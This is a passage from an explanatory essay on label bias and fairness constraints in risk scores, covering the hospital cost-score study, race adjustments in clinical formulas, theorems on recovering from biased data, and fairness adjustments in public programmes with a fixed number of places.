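In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race as an input, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

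| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicted the outcome it was trained to predict. The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score band, a difference that chance could easily explain.

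After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health, which the test also measured. But the change removed most of the gap without a new statistical technique. The new label was still experimental in 2019, when the researchers and the manufacturer were working towards a version for hospitals to use.

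### A loss on the records can be a real gain

If a hospital replaced the model trained on total cost with the one trained on chronic conditions, the new model would clearly be worse at identifying high-cost patients and better at identifying sick ones. The patients it ranks highest account for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, a fall of 27%, and for 14.8% of chronic conditions instead of 10.5%, a rise of 41%.

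A constraint cannot improve on the best rule for finding ill patients, but the cost score was not that rule. An adjustment might select a Black patient with expected costs of $33,000 and five conditions instead of a white patient with expected costs of $36,000 and three conditions. The selected patient would then have $3,000 less in expected costs, the recorded label, but two more conditions, the true target.

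However, a fairness constraint does not always produce such gains. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the score already selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Demographic parity would have reduced their share of those selected to 11.9%, although the evidence on illness shows that it should have risen.

### Why separate thresholds repair only part of the problem

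A hospital could instead keep the cost score and set a lower cut-off for Black patients. Suppose, for example, that each group has 100 patients, 20 of them very ill, and the programme has 40 places in total. In either group, the ten patients with the highest predicted costs include 9 who are very ill, the next ten include 6, the next ten 3 and the next ten 2. Because Black patients cost less, a single cut-off admits 30 white patients and 10 Black patients.

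- The single cut-off finds 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 very ill white patients and 9 very ill Black patients, a total of 27.
- Separate thresholds that admit 20 patients from each group find 15 in each, a total of 30.
- A score trained on a better label might put 9 very ill patients in each group's first ten and 8 in the second. With 20 places for each group, it finds 34.

The thresholds help by replacing ten white patients, three of whom are very ill, with ten Black patients, six of whom are very ill. Moving the thresholds any further would lose more very ill patients than it gained. The hospital still misses ten very ill patients, five in each group, because healthier members of their own group have higher expected costs. White patients who live far from a clinic or cannot take time off work also cost less than their illness would suggest, and a single threshold for all white patients does not correct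 for this.

The hospital data suggest that ranking within groups matters a great deal. In another simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues kept the number of patients enrolled from each band of the cost score fixed and varied only who was chosen within the band. Choosing at random covered 3.4% of all chronic conditions, while choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions covered 6.4%, with the same share of costs. The Black share of enrolled patients also rose, from 18.3% to 26.9%, but this explains little of the gain. If Black patients had about a quarter more conditions than white patients with the same score, as they did at the 97th percentile, the change in racial composition alone would increase the number of conditions covered by only about 2%. The rest of the gain came from distinguishing between patients of the same race with similar scores, which no threshold on the cost score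 can do.

Setting the thresholds correctly also requires data on illness, and a manufacturer with such data could usually retrain the score instead. Separate thresholds may still be the best option for a hospital that cannot change the model it has bought.

Leaving information out of a model can sometimes improve the ranking, even without a better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used the synthetic copy of their hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 pieces of information and a smaller one using 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

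Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping an input reduces a model's squared error on the true target if two conditions hold. The first is that the model's prediction is linear in that input. The second is that, among people who are alike in every other input, the input rises with the recorded label but falls with the true target, or the reverse. For example, suppose two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one sees doctors far more often. That patient will probably cost more next year, but the other may well be more ill, because doctors have had fewer chances to find what is wrong. If so, a model that uses the number of visits to predict cost will give the higher score to the patient who is less ill.

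### What data record and what they stand for

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a general theory around this difference. They call the qualities that a decision maker cares about, such as illness or academic ability, the construct space. The measurements, such as medical costs or exam results, make up the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space directly, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

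- "What you see is what you get": the measurements preserve the real differences between people, apart from a small error.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of the true quality, so any large gap between their measurements is an error. A decision maker can also adopt this as a policy, treating the groups as equal because the gap comes from circumstances outside people's control.

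If measurements are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly also gives similar treatment to people who really are similar. A yes-or-no decision can never achieve this completely, because two almost identical people can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. If the groups are really equal, a rule that gives them the same distribution of decisions avoids discrimination. Friedler and colleagues show that neither rule guarantees fair treatment under the other assumption. If the groups really differ in qualifications, for instance, equal results mean that some members of the better-qualified group lose out to less qualified members of the other.

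Structural bias here means measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. It can exist alongside a real difference between the groups, as it did in the hospital. Costs understated the illness of Black patients, who were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients. Neither accepting the costs as accurate nor assuming that the two groups were equally healthy fits this case. The first left sick Black patients without places, and the second would have led the hospital to enrol even fewer of them.

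### The objection that any label can be called biased

If nobody can observe the true target, anyone who dislikes a result can declare the labels biased and choose the adjustment that produces the result they want. Assuming that all groups are equal makes this especially easy, because it treats any gap between them entirely as error. Friedler and colleagues ask designers to state their assumptions openly, which helps others challenge them but does not show that they are true. People who defend an existing score can likewise assume, with just as little evidence, that the records are accurate.

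A designer needs evidence of the direction and approximate size of a label's error, not just evidence that the label has some bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes measurement bias as inevitable, and if every label is biased, that fact cannot justify one adjustment over another.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness with both blood tests and counts of chronic conditions. Blood tests don't depend on insurance claims, so a low medical bill does not make a patient's blood sugar look better. The count of chronic conditions is less independent, because it relies on doctors' diagnoses. But patients with poor access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, so this count probably understates how ill the Black patients were. If unequal access was responsible for the score's bias, Black patients should also have cost less than white patients with the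 same illnesses, and they did. The manufacturer then found the same pattern in a much larger national dataset.

Where such data are scarce, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model on can show which of several models works best. If that is impossible, researchers can simulate the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. An adjustment that helps only under an extreme assumption has weak support. This matters for re-arrest, where the true outcome is much harder to observe than illness. Other researchers have proved when a fairness constraint can recover the best rule from biased data, but their theorems also assume a particular kind of bias.

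The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, but the number of chronic conditions, which the hospital study uses to measure illness, is also only a proxy for that benefit. Some very ill patients may gain less from a nurse's help than some healthier ones. The data show that cost is a poor measure of illness, but finding out who benefits would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra care.

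### Race in clinical formulas

The cost score did not include race, but many medical formulas have openly used it. Until recently, the standard American calculator for heart disease risk used separate equations for Black patients and everyone else. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports the new race-free guidelines describes having to ask patients their race, or guess it, before the computer would calculate their risk.

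The best-known dispute is about kidney function. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product. Researchers had observed higher average creatinine in Black patients than in others with the same measured kidney function, so the formula raised Black patients' results by about 16%. For example, it would have raised a result of 55, which is below the usual warning level of 60, to about 64. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), the adjustment delayed diagnoses and made patients wait longer to qualify for transplants. In 2021 American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race.

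Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, reviews a test of the new formula on 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The formula lowered results by 9 to 10 points for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese descent. The share of Ghanaian participants below 60 rose from 1.4% to 2.9%, while among participants of non-African descent it fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. Hardly anyone moved to a different category of heart risk. But the participants were 44 years old on average, and few had results near 60, where the change matters most. The study also did not track who later became ill, so it cannot show which formula predicts better.

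Removing race from a clinical algorithm can also harm the patients this is meant to protect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants had slightly more cancer than white participants but were less likely to report relatives with the disease, probably because their family histories were less well known or recorded. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants but with no difference in odds among Black participants.

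A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. As a result, it lowered Black participants' predicted risk too much when they reported no family history. When Zink and colleagues let the weight differ by race, Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Removing race again would have meant recommending screening to fewer Black patients. Letting the weight differ also made the model slightly more accurate. Its chance of ranking someone who developed cancer above someone who did not rose from 60.6% to 61.3%.

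Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the label, the outcome a score is trained to predict, is biased. Their study had a faulty input but a fairly reliable label, a cancer diagnosis. The score in the hospital study was trained on the wrong label, cost instead of illness. Adding race would have changed little, because the score already predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

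Including race may make a model more accurate but change few decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found large gains in accuracy but only modest gains for patients. Most people received the same recommendation with or without race in the model. The rest were so close to the cut-off that screening made little difference to their expected welfare. Leaving race out may therefore do little harm when a hospital can screen everyone above a fixed risk.

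Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* that models with race may bring larger benefits when places are limited. Their comparison assumes that these models estimate risk accurately, so it does not cover a score trained on the wrong outcome.

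## Simulated biased data: when a fairness constraint raises accuracy

The researchers who studied the hospital score could compare it with blood tests. When no such check exists, researchers can construct data with known outcomes, corrupt the data in a known way, impose a fairness constraint, and compare the resulting decisions with the true outcomes.

### Underrated applicants

The lender again has 100 applicants in each of groups A and B, but now the two groups are equally creditworthy. Each group has 50 strong applicants, who repay with probability 0.8, and 50 weak ones, who repay with probability 0.2. With correct scores and a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 50 people in each group, and 80% of its decisions are correct.

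Now suppose that past records understate how often 30 of B's strong applicants repay, so the model gives each of them a score of 0.45. The lender then approves 50 people in A and only 20 in B. Each of the 30 wrong rejections reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6, for a total of 18, and true accuracy drops to 71%.

Demographic parity restores the lost accuracy by making the lender close a gap of 30 approvals. According to the lender's records, approving someone with a score of 0.45 loses 0.1 correct decisions on average, while rejecting one of A's strong applicants loses 0.6. The lender therefore lowers B's threshold to just below 0.45 and approves exactly the 30 people it had underrated. True accuracy rises nine points, back to 80%. Accuracy on the recorded labels falls from 76.25% to 74.75%, because only 45% of these 30 people are recorded as repaying. A lender that trusted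 its records would therefore wrongly conclude that the fairness constraint had reduced accuracy.

Equal opportunity does almost as well, with a true accuracy of 79%. It depends on the recorded repayers, and the only repayers missing from the records are strong applicants, so weak applicants make up too large a share of B's recorded repayers. Even after approving all of B's strong applicants, the lender finds a small gap in true positive rates, which it closes by turning away about three strong applicants in A.

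The constraint lowers accuracy instead if the model gives the same low score to the 30 underrated applicants and B's 50 weak ones. To reach demographic parity, the lender might then pick 30 of these 80 at random. On average it would get about 11 strong applicants and 19 weak ones, and true accuracy would fall from 71% to 68.75%. Correcting the labels would not help either, because the 80 people repay 42.5% of the time on average, and a lender that cannot tell them apart does best to reject them all. Moving a threshold can restore lost accuracy only if the score still ranks people correctly within their own group.

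### A model of missing and mislabelled records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint undoes such damage completely. In their model, the best rule selects the same share of both groups and is wrong about a share e of people, regardless of whether it selects or rejects them. The groups' base rates are therefore equal. The training data describe group A accurately but have two faults for group B:

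- Missing records: only a share k of B's positives and a share n of its negatives reach the training data. Good candidates may have had other options and never applied, for instance.
- Mislabelled positives: the data show a share m of the remaining positives as negatives. This could happen if a prejudiced manager had graded the CVs used for training.

Both faults occur at random, so a positive whom the best rule would select is as likely to be missing or mislabelled as a positive it would reject.

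In the lender's case, e is 0.2. If the records wrongly show seven of every 16 repayers in B as defaulters, B's strong applicants appear to repay 45% of the time and its weak ones about 11%. A model trained only to minimise recorded errors therefore rejects everyone in B, and its true accuracy is 65%.

Equal opportunity prevents the lender from rejecting everyone in B alone. That would give B a true positive rate of zero, so the lender would have to reject everyone in A as well, where the labels are correct and the mistakes lower recorded accuracy. Approving the strong applicants in both groups gives each a true positive rate of 80%, even on the faulty records, because mislabelling removed the same proportion of repayers from the strong and the weak. This rule has a recorded accuracy of 73%, compared with 61% for rejecting everyone, so the training procedure selects it and true accuracy rises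 to 80%.

Let s be group B's share of the population. Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if two inequalities hold:

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s · [(1 − e) · k · (1 − 2m) − e · n] > 0

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s · [(1 − e) · n − e · k · (1 − 2m)] > 0.

The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than selecting everyone. In both conditions, the first term comes from A's accurate labels and the second term from B's faulty ones. The conditions are easier to meet when group B is small and the error rate e is low. If B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one-third, they hold however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

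The proof has three steps:

1. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty data, because the faults remove positives at the same rate on both sides of the cut-off.
2. Suppose another rule also satisfies equal opportunity, but within one group it rejects some people it should select and selects some it should reject. Reversing some of both mistakes, in the right proportion, keeps the true positive rate the same and reduces recorded errors. This can continue until the rule errs in only one direction. Equal opportunity then requires it to err in the same direction, and by the same amount, in the other group.
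3. As that amount grows, recorded errors change along a straight line. The rule with the fewest errors must therefore be at one end of a line: the best rule, rejecting everyone or selecting everyone. The two inequalities rule out the last two.

### Which methods recover the best rule

Blum and Stangl compared four methods. In the table, "Yes" means that the method recovers the best rule. For the first two methods, this requires the relevant inequalities to hold.

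| Method | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both, with missing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because it also requires equal false positive rates. The best rule, approving all the strong applicants, violates this constraint because the lender's records show that it approved 20% of defaulters in A and 38% in B. The rates differ because many of B's recorded defaulters actually repaid.

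Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from one group's data. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are positives, but half of B's positives are missing from the data. A rule that selects exactly the positives then selects half of A but only a third of the people recorded in B, so it appears unfair by this measure.

Mislabelling is different because it leaves everyone in the data and does not change selection rates. In the example with mislabelled repayers, both demographic parity and equal opportunity lead the lender to the best rule. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives conditions under which demographic parity succeeds, including in some cases with missing positives. The two papers seem to disagree because Blum and Stangl count selection rates in the depleted training data, while Sharma and Deshpande's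 conditions fit a population whose make-up has not changed. The case more favourable to demographic parity is realistic, since a decision maker can count selection rates among all applicants without knowing any outcomes.

Reweighting counts each recorded positive in B more than once, until positives make up the same share of B as of A. This restores the true probabilities if positives are missing from the data, but only approximates them if positives are mislabelled. In the lender's case, each recorded repayer in B counts about 2.6 times, which raises the estimated probability of repayment to 68% for strong applicants and 24% for weak ones. These fall on the correct sides of 50%, so the decisions are right, but a lender with a different threshold could still make wrong ones. This may explain why *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines one of the experiments described below, concludes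 that reweighting corrects for missing records but not for wrong labels.

When the data have both faults, reweighting can leave the bias uncorrected. Suppose B has 24 positives and 72 negatives, and a perfect rule exists. The data omit two-thirds of the negatives and mislabel half of the positives, which leaves 12 recorded positives and 36 recorded negatives. Positives still make up a quarter of B, as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people the rule should select are recorded as negatives, so selecting all the people it should produces as many errors on the training data as rejecting everyone in B.

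### From constrained training to thresholds

Blum and Stangl's theorem concerns training, in which a procedure with unlimited data searches all the available rules. Sharma and Deshpande connect it to post-processing. If someone in B has a true probability p of a positive outcome, a model that fits the faulty data perfectly gives them the score

(1 − m) · p / (p + (n / k) · (1 − p)).

This score is too low when positives are missing or mislabelled, but it always rises with p, so it still ranks everyone in B correctly. For example, if three-quarters of B's positives are missing, a true probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.5, and 0.2 becomes about 0.06. Group-specific thresholds on the finished score can therefore have the same effect as constrained training.

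Sharma and Deshpande also prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result to populations in which the chance of an error varies from person to person, up to e.

These models have nobody near the cut-off. In Blum and Stangl's version, everyone has a probability of either e or 1 − e, so a threshold can be quite wrong and still separate the two kinds of people. In real data, many people are near the cut-off, where even a slightly wrong threshold produces wrong decisions. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the decision maker set aside everyone whose probability is between e and 1 − e, perhaps for a person to review. Under the same inequalities, equal opportunity then recovers the best decisions for everyone else, whatever the distribution of probabilities, provided those decisions satisfy equal opportunity in the true population. If e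 is 0.2, the decision maker would set aside everyone between 20% and 80%, a large share of cases in many applications.

### A reserved place on a shortlist

Blum and Stangl took their idea from a model of hiring that Kleinberg and Raghavan published in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018). A committee chooses a few finalists from two groups of candidates, and the organisation benefits from the finalists' true potential. The committee judges group A correctly but divides each group B candidate's potential by a factor greater than 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan study the effect of reserving at least one place on the shortlist for a candidate from group B. They call this the Rooney Rule, after a policy for hiring coaches in American professional football.

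Suppose the committee has two places to fill. The candidates in A have potentials of 10, 7 and 5, and those in B have potentials of 12 and 6, which the committee halves to 6 and 3. Without a reserved place, it picks the 10 and the 7, for a total potential of 17. With one place reserved for B, it picks the 10 and the 12, for a total of 22. But if B's best candidate had a potential of only 6, the reserved place would reduce the total from 17 to 16.

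More generally, let a be the potential of the weakest finalist from A, b the potential of B's best candidate, and f the factor by which the committee underrates B. The committee passes over B's best candidate when b is below f · a. Reserving a place then changes the total potential by b − a, which is a gain if b is between a and f · a and a loss if b is below a. A stronger bias widens the range in which the organisation gains, and a larger pool of candidates in B makes it more likely that b exceeds a. Whether the rule raises the total on average therefore depends on the size of the bias and how potential is distributed.

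The rule works without anyone knowing f, but the committee must rank B's candidates correctly against each other, just as the lender's score had to rank B's applicants. Otherwise, the reserved place may go to the wrong person.

### Experiments scored on the true labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness disappears when models are scored on unbiased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch, with true labels that did not depend on group. For others, they took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and removed some people so that both groups reoffended at the same rate. They then added label bias against one group. The models included an ordinary classifier and three that aimed for demographic parity: one with a fairness penalty in training, one with reweighted data, and one that also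 applied the penalty to extra records without labels.

The fairer models were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when tested against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. They sometimes looked less accurate when tested against the biased labels. These results are averages over ten datasets or random splits.

When Wick and colleagues also made positives from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data, the penalty on training data and the reweighting both overcorrected. Their models favoured the disadvantaged group, and accuracy fell. The method that used unlabelled records kept selection rates nearly equal, because those records still reflected the whole population. A decision maker with a finished score can benefit in the same way by setting thresholds on current applicants instead of old training data.

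One objection is that the experiment assumes its conclusion, since the researchers made the groups equal and then found that treating them equally helped. Wick and colleagues reply that equal groups make an improvement possible but don't guarantee it. A random classifier, for instance, is fair but inaccurate. The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the groups are equal in any particular real setting. According to the summary published by NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared, the reviewers found the experimental validation weak but accepted the paper for its ideas. The school data in *ABCFair* are useful support because they show the same pattern in real pupils.

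Dutta and colleagues, in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, illustrate their theorem with an invented exam. In each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-off is 2 for A and 2.5 for B. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of qualified people in A and 6.7% in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 2 makes these rates equal, as equal opportunity requires, but reduces accuracy in B from 93.3% to 90.9%.

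Suppose that the exam overstates the scores of unqualified people in B, who would average 0 on a better one. On that better exam, the fair cut-off of 2 is 97.7% accurate for B, while 2.5 is 96.3% accurate. The fair cut-off is therefore more accurate, but only if the exam is flawed in exactly this way. Dutta and colleagues also consider giving B a second test, on which qualified people average one point more than unqualified people. This raises the accuracy of the fair rule on the actual data from 90.9% to 92.7%, and the gain does not depend on any assumption about a better exam.

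Theorems that assume unlimited data may also be of little use for datasets of ordinary size. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues simulated Blum and Stangl's model with missing positives in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022). Group B made up 20% of the population, each person had three characteristics, and even the best rule was wrong 40% of the time. They trained a simple model under equalised odds and measured how often it agreed with the best rule on new, unbiased data. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

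| Training examples | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of B's positives missing, the fair model agreed with the best rule on only 64% of group B. With 3,000 examples, the constraint made the model worse than ordinary training when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. With 30,000, it helped at almost every level of bias. A small bias can be hard to correct because the constraint's own estimation errors can outweigh it. Post-processing gave similar results, but with 300 examples it sometimes could not run because the original model had selected nobody in one group.

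Akpinar and colleagues then tested other faults, using 30,000 examples. When they removed 99% of group B at random, agreement within B fell to 69%. When they deleted one of the three characteristics for everyone in B, it fell to 64%. A constraint cannot replace information missing from the data. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also uses synthetic data to study types of bias separately, and warns that some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

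### When base rates really differ

Blum and Stangl's theorem requires equal base rates. Without them, the best rule usually violates equal opportunity even on perfect data. In one setting of the simulations by Akpinar and colleagues, the best rule selects 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and its true positive rates are 86% and 60%. No method that requires equal true positive rates can recover that rule. When 40% of B's positives were missing in this setting, the model trained under equalised odds agreed with the best rule on only 42% of group B, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

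A constraint can still help if the bias is severe enough. The lender's original applicants include 50 strong applicants in A and only 20 in B. If the records mislabel a random 30% of B's repayers, B's strong applicants score 0.56, and the lender still approves them without any constraint. Its true accuracy is 80%, and equal opportunity would reduce it to 74.4%. If the records mislabel 40%, the strong applicants score 0.48, and the lender rejects everyone in B. True accuracy is then 74%, and equal opportunity raises it to 74.4%. A rather small difference in the records' error rate therefore determines whether the constraint lowers accuracy by 5.6 points or raises it by 0.4.

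Wick and colleagues found a similar turning point in the COMPAS data when they left the real difference in reoffending rates in place. With little added label bias, the fair models were less accurate on the true labels than the ordinary classifier, but they overtook it as the bias increased. A decision maker therefore needs to estimate how large the bias is compared with the real difference between the groups.

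The type of intervention also matters when base rates differ. In tests by Akpinar and colleagues, post-processing matched the best rule's decisions less often than constrained training did. Post-processing had to equalise the error rates exactly on the biased data, while constrained training could leave a small difference if that improved accuracy. A decision maker who suspects that base rates differ may therefore do better to reduce the gap in error rates than to eliminate it.

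### When the population changes after training

Base rates can also change after a model goes into use. A disease may spread faster in one group, or a recession may hit one group's jobs harder. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this case on the assumption that people with the same outcome and group still have the same mix of characteristics as before. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a rule that satisfied equal opportunity or equalised odds in training continues to do so. Demographic parity is less stable. If b is a group's base rate, its selection rate is

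b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR.

Suppose a lender's true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20% in both groups, A and B. If both base rates are 50%, it approves half of each group. If B's base rate rises to 70%, it approves 62% of B and still 50% of A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a rule that predicts better than chance in both groups can satisfy demographic parity before and after a change in base rates only if the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other.

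Dropping group B's positives at random from the training data lowers B's base rate there but leaves the characteristics of its positives and negatives unchanged. Equal opportunity and equalised odds therefore carry over from Blum and Stangl's depleted data to the real population, while demographic parity does not.

The rule can remain fair while becoming less accurate. If B's base rate fell from 50% to 10%, only 31% of B's strong applicants would repay, so approving them would usually be a mistake. The rule would still satisfy equal opportunity, and a lender that monitored only that criterion would not notice the loss of accuracy.

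For decision makers who must maintain demographic parity when base rates change, Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates from current applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known. The method then corrects each score for the change and chooses new thresholds. In a simulation in which the groups' base rates went from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 to 2.0 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2%. New thresholds without corrected scores reduced the gap to 2.3 points, so most of the reduction came from the thresholds. But the gap in error rates grew from about 3 to 15 points.

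In tests on census data about income, accuracy fell more when the new base rates were further apart. With base rates of 20% and 25%, the method cut the gap in selection rates from 14.9 percentage points to 0.4, and accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. With base rates of 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

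## Four public programmes with a fixed number of places

Many public programmes have fewer places than people who need them. If a programme always fills its places, a fairness adjustment can change who gets a place but not how many people do. The adjustment reduces accuracy if more places then go to people who did not need them. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured this loss on the records of four programmes and found almost none.

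### The programmes and their gaps

In each case, a model predicts a bad outcome and the programme helps those with the highest scores.

- **Mental-health outreach.** Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to reach people with a history of mental-health needs before they went back to jail. It could contact 500 people every four months. About 12% of those eligible returned to jail within a year. Among those who did, the unadjusted model selected white people at a rate 50% higher than non-white people.
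- **Housing inspections.** San Jose, California, cannot inspect all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. The model chose 500, and the base rate of violations was 43%. It found a larger share of the violations in neighbourhoods with a median income above $55,000 than in poorer ones.
- **School dropout.** El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to support 10,000 of about 300,000 students in the state of San Salvador, where the base rate of dropping out was 25%. Rodolfa and colleagues compared students who were much older than their classmates with all other students. The true positive rates differed by as much as 250%.
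- **Classroom crowdfunding.** Teachers use the American website DonorsChoose to ask the public for classroom supplies, and 24% of the requests in the data missed their funding target. The researchers imagined a service that would advise 1,000 teachers in each two-month period, and compared schools with many poor pupils with other schools. They included this case because its data are public, so that others can repeat the analysis.

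The size of the dropout gap is uncertain. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), a later paper on the same four problems, puts all the initial gaps between 30% and 100%. Its text gives no other figure for housing or crowdfunding.

### Dividing the places between groups

These programmes offer help, so the main harm is to miss someone who needs it. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore aimed for equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates, which they call recall. Their method has four steps:

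1. Train a model on old data and use it to score a later set of people whose outcomes are already known.
2. Rank each group by score. Next to each person, write the share of the group's positives found by that point in the list.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share and go down the merged list until the places run out. The groups now have almost the same true positive rate, and the number of people taken from each group is its allocation.
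4. Retrain the model on newer data, score a still later set of people, and give each group's places to its highest scorers.

The method carries forward each group's number of places rather than its cut-off, because scores can drift over time and an old cut-off might then select too many or too few people. Testing on later data also shows whether the adjustment still works after conditions have changed.

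Some of the same researchers had already tried this with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which wanted to prepare social-service plans for 150 people likely to face another minor criminal case (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020, *Case Study*). Without adjustment, 109 of the 150 highest scorers had a new case or jail booking within six months, but the list contained too few Hispanic people. Equalising the true positive rates reduced that number to 106, so precision (the share of selected people who have the outcome) fell from 72.7% to 70.7%.

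The office could also have prepared 218 plans instead of 150, which would have meant 45% more work. It could then have kept everyone on the original list and raised the other groups to about the highest group's true positive rate. That rate was only 0.81%, because more than 18,000 people returned in those six months.

A fixed number of places also changes the problem of levelling down. A lender can reach equal opportunity by refusing more loans to the better-off group without lending more to anyone else, but a programme that fills all its places must give any place it takes from one group to someone in another. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) prove in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that if such a programme raises the lowest true positive rate as far as it can, the groups end up with equal rates. As long as one group has a higher rate, some of its places could still go to a group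 with a lower rate.

### Precision before and after

The first experiment used a single test period in Johnson County. Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained and compared its precision before and after. Precision fell by 0.0006 on average, which is 0.3 of a person in a programme with 500 places. The standard deviation of the change was 0.0087, or about four people.

They then repeated the test over several periods in all four programmes. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps in true positive rates, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

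| Programme | Places | Test periods | p-value for the change in precision | One percentage point of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach | 500 | 10 | 0.84 | 5 people |
| Housing inspections | 500 | 9 | 0.47 | 5 properties |
| School dropout | 10,000 | 5 | 0.71 | 100 students |
| Classroom crowdfunding | 1,000 | 10 | 0.83 | 10 requests |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adjustment had no effect. None of these p-values is close to 0.05, the level below which a difference is usually called statistically significant.

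In Johnson County, precision also stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number of places. Choosing a separate best model for each group did not improve precision, and it equalised the rates less reliably for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort. In a group that small, the model that looked best often did so by chance. The method then overestimated how many positives it would find in that group and gave it too few places.

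### Why moving a few places loses so little

The people who gain or lose places are all close to the cut-off, so they have similar chances of the outcome, and the loss can be small.

Suppose the scores are calibrated and the programme starts with a single cut-off at probability t. It then moves m places from group A to group B. Let n_A and n_B be the number of people in each group per unit of probability near the cut-off. For example, if n_A is 2,000, a band one percentage point wide near the cut-off contains 20 people from A.

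1. The people in A who lose their places are the m just above the cut-off. They occupy a band of width m / n_A, so their average probability is t + m / (2n_A).
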